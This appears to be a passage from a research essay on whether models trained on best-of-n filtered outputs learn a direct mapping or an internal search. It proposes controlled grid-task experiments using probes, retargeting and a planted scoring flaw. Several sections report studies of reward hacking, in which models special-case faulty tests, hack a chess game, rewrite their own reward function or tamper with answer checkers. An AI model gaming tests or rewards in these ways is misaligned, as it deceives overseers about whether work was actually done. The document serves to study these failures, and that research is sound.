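Training may also need to include some multi-part problems from the start. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems in which each part used the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but none if it hadn't, even though the models could already solve the individual parts.

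The paper notes a tension with results by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine string operations it had learned only separately. Next-token training on the same data did not teach this, which suggests that imitation may be a weaker way to learn new combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a similar string task and reports that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy across chains of different lengths.

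Reinforcement learning does not always achieve this either. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on separate data-structure skills did not learn enough to combine them, while models trained on combined tasks learned both the skills and how they interact. A filter that keeps whole patches also provides combined examples. So did Chaudhry's training data, which had problems with two to five steps, but the policies that imitated its answers improved little, if at all, on problems with six to eight steps.

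### What a filter passes on besides its criterion

A network that imitates a filtered output learns from all of it, even if the filter checked only one property. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), the unchecked parts influenced the network more than the checked property did.

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as a hack. When the researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model hacked in 28 percent of its answers. They used best-of-10 sampling to choose honest answers, removed any remaining hacks and inspected the data by hand, which left 146 examples.

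The researchers trained one copy of the model on these answers with the instruction still in the prompt, and its hack rate fell. They trained another copy on the same answers with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, this second copy hacked significantly more often than the original model, although none of its training examples contained a hack. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction left in. One commenter objected to this comparison because a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

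The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of the reasoning texts in the training data mentioned test cases, 32 percent included an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. The model had usually still written an honest program after such reasoning, but training made this kind of reasoning more common overall.

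They also trained other OpenAI models on the same data to test whether the answers carried hidden signals that influence only copies of the model that wrote them. Removing the instruction always led to more hacking than leaving it in, so hidden signals cannot be the whole explanation. After training, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training.

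A commenter recognized the method as *prompt self-distillation*. In this method, developers generate outputs with a special prompt and then train the model on those outputs without the prompt, so that the model behaves as though the prompt were always there. On this reading, the instruction influenced every answer, and the filter removed only its most obvious effect.

A hypothetical example shows how this could produce both the rise and the fall. Suppose a model hacks in 40 percent of answers when its reasoning focuses on the tests and in 2 percent otherwise. With the instruction, it reasons this way in 60 percent of answers. After the researchers remove every hack, such reasoning still appears in 48 percent of the remaining examples. If training teaches the model to reason this way equally often without the instruction, but leaves the two hack rates unchanged, it will hack in 20 percent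 of answers. That would be a rise for a model that began at 6 percent because it focused on the tests in 10 percent of answers, and a fall for one that began at 36 percent because it did so in 90 percent.

Alex Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, thinks the result supports the view that training strengthens the computations behind an output. Another commenter pointed out that it shows this only for reasoning that appears in the text. Training makes that text more likely through whatever internal change is easiest, which need not strengthen the computation that first produced it. Similarly, a network that learns to copy a good patch need not learn the search that produced it. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would help to explain the effect.

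The experiment counts against the idea that a network trained on filtered outputs will adopt the filter's criterion as its goal. No training example contained a hack, yet the network hacked more often after training. But the hack rate fell when the prompts stayed the same, as they do in ordinary filtered imitation.

Networks sometimes generalize from selected outputs to a purpose those outputs share. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models fine-tuned on examples of gaming a metric. The researchers tested them in new settings, where they could raise their scores by choosing a more generous grader or rewriting their own reward function. In a chess test, the fine-tuned model tried to hack the game 94 percent of the time. A network that had learned the score as an objective would be expected to pursue it by unfamiliar means. But the base model had already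 learned the concept of cheating in pretraining, and fine-tuning may just have made that concept more active everywhere, like the fixed vectors that made models cautious or risk-seeking.

The base model's family also affects how far learned test exploitation spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some types, models in the GPT-OSS family used held-out types significantly more often. Models in the Qwen family did so only when explicitly asked to hack. This difference suggests that imitation alone does not determine whether a network learns to exploit tests in general or learns only a few particular tricks.

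### Exploiting errors in the score

When a learned reward model does the filtering, its mistakes affect which outputs the network imitates. Best-of-n limits the damage from any single mistake. If a reward model scores one output 10 units too high, the ideal policy in reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty of strength one makes that output about 22,000 times as likely as it would with the correct score. Best-of-16 uses only the ranking of outputs, so it can make an output at most 16 times as likely as it was before filtering, however large the error.

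Sessa and colleagues give a second reason to expect best-of-n to be more robust, though they present this robustness as a conjecture. Apart from a small correction, best-of-n produces the same distribution as reinforcement learning would if the reward were the logarithm of an output's score quantile. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises this reward by 3.9, while moving from the 50th to the top raises it by only 0.7. This mainly rewards avoiding bad outputs, and gives much less reward for finding extremely high-scoring ones, where errors in the score are most dangerous.

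The BOND experiments do not test this directly. The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter model Gemma with a repeated form of BOND and with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, at four strengths of the divergence penalty. For a given divergence from the base policy, BOND achieved a higher reward than any of the REINFORCE runs. But the reward is the reward model's own score, so a policy that was better at exploiting that model's errors would also score higher. The full BOND method is also not pure imitation.

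Best-of-n can exploit errors in a reward model even without training the policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that treated one reward model as the truth and trained substitutes on its preferences. As n grew, selecting by a substitute sometimes raised the true reward and then lowered it, and sometimes lowered it from the start. Errors in the preference labels and less training data for the substitute both made the problem worse. A softer rule, which does not always take the top-scoring output, could keep the true reward close to its peak. A policy that exactly imitated the selected outputs would reproduce any such decline.

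Automatic tests make a different kind of mistake when they pass outputs produced by cheating. *Countdown-Code* studies this in a version of the number puzzle where a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the code that checks its answer. The paper reports that models can learn to tamper from supervised fine-tuning when as little as 1 percent of the training examples contain tampering.

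## Experiments that could tell a learned mapping from a learned search

The networks that researchers have examined differ in data, training signal and architecture, so it is hard to attribute any one behaviour to the filter. A study could settle the question by training matched copies of one base policy on a task with an exactly computable score, then applying the same behavioural and internal tests to every copy.

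### A task and five kinds of network

In a suitable task, the policy reads a map of a 7-by-7 grid with walls and coins and writes a route of eight moves. Red coins are worth three points and blue coins one. Each map also has a square that doubles the points collected so far whenever the route enters it. A short program computes the score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The base policy is a small transformer trained on routes from a simple program that heads for randomly chosen objects and sometimes takes a wrong step. The transformer writes no reasoning, so it would have to do any comparison of routes internally.

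The study needs five kinds of network:

- A filtered arm trains copies of the base policy on the best of 16 sampled routes for each of 200,000 maps.
- A random arm trains on one of the same 16 routes, drawn at random. These copies should stay close to the base policy, and any change in them comes from the extra training.
- A reinforcement-learning arm uses the same maps, the same score and an equal number of sampled routes.
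- The positive control is a network that searches by design. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, which runs a tree search over internally represented future states.
- The negative control is a network that can only memorize. It trains on 20,000 maps, each with the winning route from some other map, until it reproduces nearly all of them. Searching the map could not help, because the route has nothing to do with it.

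A test that detects search in the memorizing network, or misses it in TreeQN, is of little use on the network trained on filtered outputs. TreeQN is not a transformer, so a test that works on it may still miss search in a transformer. Researchers should also run every test on the base policy, which may already search before training on filtered outputs.

These experiments could follow the statistical practice in Chaudhry's comparison of filtered imitation and reinforcement learning. Chaudhry registered the predictions, and the results that would refute them, before any training. Chaudhry counted a difference as an effect only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between training runs and had the same direction on harder problems.

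The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the filtered arm.

| Test | Direct mapping | Criterion representation without search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | Ratios above 16 are scattered or reflect sharpening | Ratios above 16 may favour high-scoring routes | Ratios above 16 may include excellent routes that the base policy almost never writes |
| Harder maps | Gains over the base policy fade quickly | Gains last while the learned estimates stay accurate | Gains last until the network runs out of computation |
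| Unused flaw in the score | Exploited about as often as by the base policy | Exploited only if each step already looks good | Exploited often, if the internal objective includes the flaw |
| More computation | Extra steps after training help little | Extra steps may improve the estimates a little | Extra steps help most on maps that need long lookahead |
| Probe for the criterion | No better than in the random arm | Better than in the random arm | Better than in the random arm, if the objective matches the score |
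| Rejected candidates | No separate trace of rejected routes | Scores for next moves, but no rejected routes | Rejected routes are present, and their value affects the choice |
| Retargeting | Old routes or disorder | A pull toward the new target that fails at detours | Competent routes for the new objective, including detours |

### Going beyond the target

There are 4^8 = 65,536 possible routes, few enough to compute the base policy's probability for each. Researchers can then work out the exact best-of-16 distribution for every map. Beirami and colleagues prove that, without ties,

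selected(y) = F(y)^16 − F⁻(y)^16,

where F(y) is the chance that a route from the base policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. Because best-of-16 makes no route more than 16 times as likely as before, an exact imitator's log-probability for a route is never more than log 16, or 2.77 nats, above the base policy's.

A distilled policy that exceeds this limit has gone beyond its target, but ordinary imitation errors will push some individual routes over it, so success rates are more informative. If the base policy finds the best route on a map once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 finds it about 1.6 percent of the time. A distilled policy that found it 30 percent of the time, on many such maps, would not be imitating accurately. The limit applies only to whole routes. After a bad opening, an exact imitator can be far more than 16 times as likely as the base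 policy to make a single move that rescues the route.

Large ratios can also come from *sharpening*, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines as tilting a model toward the responses it is already more certain of. Suppose the base policy gives one route a probability of 2 percent and spreads the other 98 percent evenly over 10,000 other routes. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the favoured route to 81 percent, 40 times its original probability, without using the score. A model's most certain responses are often also its best, so sharpening can raise scores too. Researchers should therefore compare routes that have the same probability under the base policy but different scores. The random arm shows how much sharpening the extra training causes by itself.

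Even if the excess follows the score, the network may not be searching. An exact imitator multiplies the probability of each move by V(s + a) / V(s). A network that used the square of this ratio would favour high-scoring routes too strongly without ever comparing two complete routes. A network that internally drew 16 routes and picked the best would stay within the limit, so small ratios are not evidence against search.

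### Harder maps and an unused flaw

Larger grids and longer routes are harder than the training maps, but they are also less familiar. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, researchers could start every training route at the left edge and then test on mirror images, which are exactly as hard. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model's moves became less accurate as grids grew and walls became denser, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

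If the filtered arm lost its gains on mirrored maps, that would suggest it had learned a mapping tied to the training layouts. It would not prove this, because a search can also depend on direction. The Sokoban networks use separate channels for each direction of movement, and a network with a similar design might search well only in directions it had practised.

New combinations of goals are another useful test. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that has learned one route past a small blue cheese to a big cheese, and another past a small pink cheese to the same big cheese. If both small cheeses are present, averaging the two learned behaviours may send the rat straight to the big cheese and make it miss the small ones, whereas a rat that planned for the combined goal would collect all three. In the coin task, some training maps could have blue coins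 only above the direct path to a red coin and others only below it, while test maps would have both.

Failure on hard maps is weak evidence against search, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that a Sokoban network that does search could not extend its plans far enough on a large board. Success is ambiguous too, because good value estimates can generalize without search. The most informative comparison is with the positive control. If the filtered arm's performance falls much faster than the control's as routes get longer, limited computation is a less likely explanation for the drop.

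The flaw is that a route can enter the doubling square repeatedly, doubling the value of a collected coin each time. In training maps, the square is at least seven steps from the start, so an eight-move route can enter it only once, and the kept routes contain no examples of repeated doubling. In test maps, the square is two steps from the start, with a coin on the way. A route can collect the coin, enter the square on the second, fourth, sixth and eighth moves by stepping on and off, and multiply the coin's value by 16.

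This arrangement is better than deleting exploits from the data, which would teach the network to avoid them. But the network could still learn that the square doubles the points only once, since both rules give every training route the same score. It could then search competently by the wrong rule and never use the flaw. Repeating the study with a pretrained language model and stating the full rule in every prompt would make a failure to exploit the flaw more informative. If the network does exploit the flaw, the result has to be compared with the exact best-of-16 distribution on the test map, because best-of-16 selection alone can make exploits up to 16 times as common as under the base policy.

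### More computation

A search should do better when it has more steps. Researchers could train versions with 4, 8 and 16 layers, and another that applies the same layers repeatedly. They could then run this last version for more repetitions without changing its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Sokoban network's solve rate improved by 4.7 percent when it received the first image of the level ten times before acting. Bush and colleagues report in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the network's ability to benefit from extra time emerged together with its internal plans.

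Improvement from extra layers alone is poor evidence of search, because the layers also add parameters that could store a mapping. Repeating the same layers more times adds no parameters, but it might only refine a single route. The prediction specific to search is that extra repetitions help mainly where the best first move depends on something many steps away, and that the distance the network can handle grows with the number of repetitions. If performance gets worse, the network may be unstable when run for more repetitions than it was trained on.

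A version that writes out its reasoning before its route would probably improve too, but perhaps only by comparing routes in the text. Researchers would also have to allow long enough answers. In Chaudhry's tests on harder problems, a length limit cut off many answers, which made the results difficult to interpret.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

On any finite set of test maps, a table that lists the right route for each map behaves exactly like a search. Testing on new maps makes a literal table implausible, because a 7-by-7 grid has about 560 trillion possible wall layouts, but it does not rule out a large set of learned rules that together cover most of them. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective from its *behavioural objective*, the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. Their example of a bottle cap has a behavioural objective too, though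 only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

Formal measures of goal-directedness make behavioural evidence more precise without removing this limit. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well the assumption that a system pursues some utility predicts its actions. For a single decision, their model of a goal-directed agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β expresses how reliably the agent pursues the utility. The measure is

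the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log model(action) − log(1/number of actions)].

To find the best model, one raises β if the system gets more utility than the model and lowers it if the system gets less, until the two match. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

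A memorized list of correct turns would also get 0.69. In the coin task, even if the filtered arm has learned a pure mapping, it should score higher than the random arm because its routes earn more points. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the situations tested and on which variables the utility may refer to. If the utility refers to the text a system writes, almost any system that always gives the same answer would look fully goal-directed. They suggest that methods based on internal mechanisms could overcome some of these limits.

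Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

(actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return).

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after taking noisy measurements of their heights. With four blocks of 5 to 10 centimetres, two chosen at random reach 15 centimetres on average and the tallest two reach 17. A model that could measure the blocks perfectly but averaged 16 centimetres would score 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks and simulated what it could achieve by combining them. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 did worse than their simulated results, often because they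 took too few measurements.

Testing a model's abilities separately could help to distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to search. Everitt and colleagues did this in a task with blocks, measuring how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it evaluated them and how well it picked the best. Researchers could run the same tests for routes on a distilled language model, then simulate a policy that combined these abilities. If the real policy did much worse than the simulation, it would evidently not be making comparisons it was capable of. A good learned mapping could still match the simulation without searching.

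Arghal and colleagues add internal evidence to behavioural tests for this reason. Their results also show that a policy can be competent at a task and still respond to irrelevant cues. GPT-OSS-20B always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Either a learned attraction to keys or a search with a slightly wrong objective could explain this.

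### Reading the criterion and the rejected routes

Because the grid is small, researchers can compute V(s) exactly for every partial route and train probes to predict it. A probe may succeed in the random arm too, so the relevant result is the difference between the arms. Researchers could also train probes for invented scores, such as one in which blue coins are worth more than red ones. Filtering should improve the probe for the real score more than it improves the others.

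Another control is to train a copy on the *worst* of 16 routes. This copy should represent the same score but use it in the opposite direction. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they trained ten models to avoid a particular word. The share of trials in which the avoided word had the lowest internal value rose from 21.9 to 27.3 percent. The change was small but in the predicted direction, and general familiarity with the word would not explain that direction.

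A successful probe still needs a causal test. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited a Sokoban network along a probe for the agent's movements, they produced the intended action in only 20.7 percent of cases, compared with 53.2 percent when they edited the movement channels directly. The probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan.

A failed probe does not prove that the network lacks a criterion. The network may store the information in a form that a simple probe cannot read, as Arghal and colleagues found when GPT-OSS-20B encoded its map nonlinearly. It may also hold the information only briefly, since written reasoning in the same model shifted internal activity from longer plans toward the next action. Or the network may use a different objective that usually agrees with the score. Even the right objective could be on another scale because, as Abel and Ho point out,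 different utility numbers can express the same preferences. Researchers should therefore test whether a probe ranks routes correctly before concluding that it has failed.

Evidence that the network considers routes and rejects them would be more specific to search. To look for it, researchers would use maps with two good routes that start in different directions, one clearly better than the other. Before the network writes its first move, they would check whether its activity represents the later squares of both routes. They would then change the activity for the square at the better route's sixth step so that it looks blocked, and check whether the network switches to the other route.

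Finding both routes is unsurprising if the network was about to choose either with similar probability, because it has to represent its own uncertainty. To count as evidence of search, the rejected route should be readable even when its final probability is close to zero. A powerful probe might also work out the second route from the map. In that case the probe is doing the planning, and it would do equally well on the memorizing network, which receives the same kind of map. If the probe finds no rejected route, the network may still have searched by comparing routes one at a time and overwriting each rejected one.

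### Retargeting

Animal researchers use a behavioural test called *reward devaluation*, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. Abel and Ho describe a version in which a rat learns to find water in a maze before experimenters move it. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. Developers could similarly tell a language model that red coins are now worthless. But a model may have learned a direct mapping from such instructions to behaviour, so changing the objective inside the network is more informative.

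*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes making AI systems safe by finding a network's internal concept of the goal researchers want, finding its search process, and directing the search at that concept. The proposal assumes that the network has a general search that accepts different goals, and that its internal concepts match ones people can recognize. Trying to redirect the search in an experiment tests the first assumption.

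In the coin task, researchers could raise the internal value of a blue coin from one point to two. A route with two blue coins would then be worth four points, so it should replace a route with one red coin, worth three, but not a route with two red coins. A search that uses these values should change its choice on exactly the maps where the ranking changes, including maps where the new best route begins with a detour. A general attraction to blue coins would change other choices too.

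Simply swapping one target for another is a weaker test, as an experiment with a maze network illustrates. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding place in the maze.

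Editing the channels only partly controlled where the network went. Mini and colleagues found that the average probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese produced a higher probability than either edit, so the network evidently had other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also changed only where the network located its target. A direct mapping from the cheese's position to the next move would have responded the same way, so this result does not show that the network was searching.

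Retargeting can also fail in a network that does search. Commenters on Wentworth's essay argued that efficient searches rely on shortcuts specific to their goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, uses heuristics for judging who is likely to win, which would be useless if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts, such as estimating distances in a maze by ignoring the walls, work for many goals. Retargeting is therefore a relatively fair test on a grid, but harder to try in programming.

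Another commenter thought that a model might consider perhaps ten plans and that most of the work would lie in generating them. Retargeting the final choice would then have a limited effect. If the ten plans were drawn independently and without regard to the new objective, the best of them would on average reach only the 91st percentile of such plans. The filtered arm might therefore improve modestly after retargeting without finding the best routes, so researchers should look for partial success as well as full competence. They should also make the same edit in the base policy and the random arm, because if those networks adapt equally well, the filter did not create the search.
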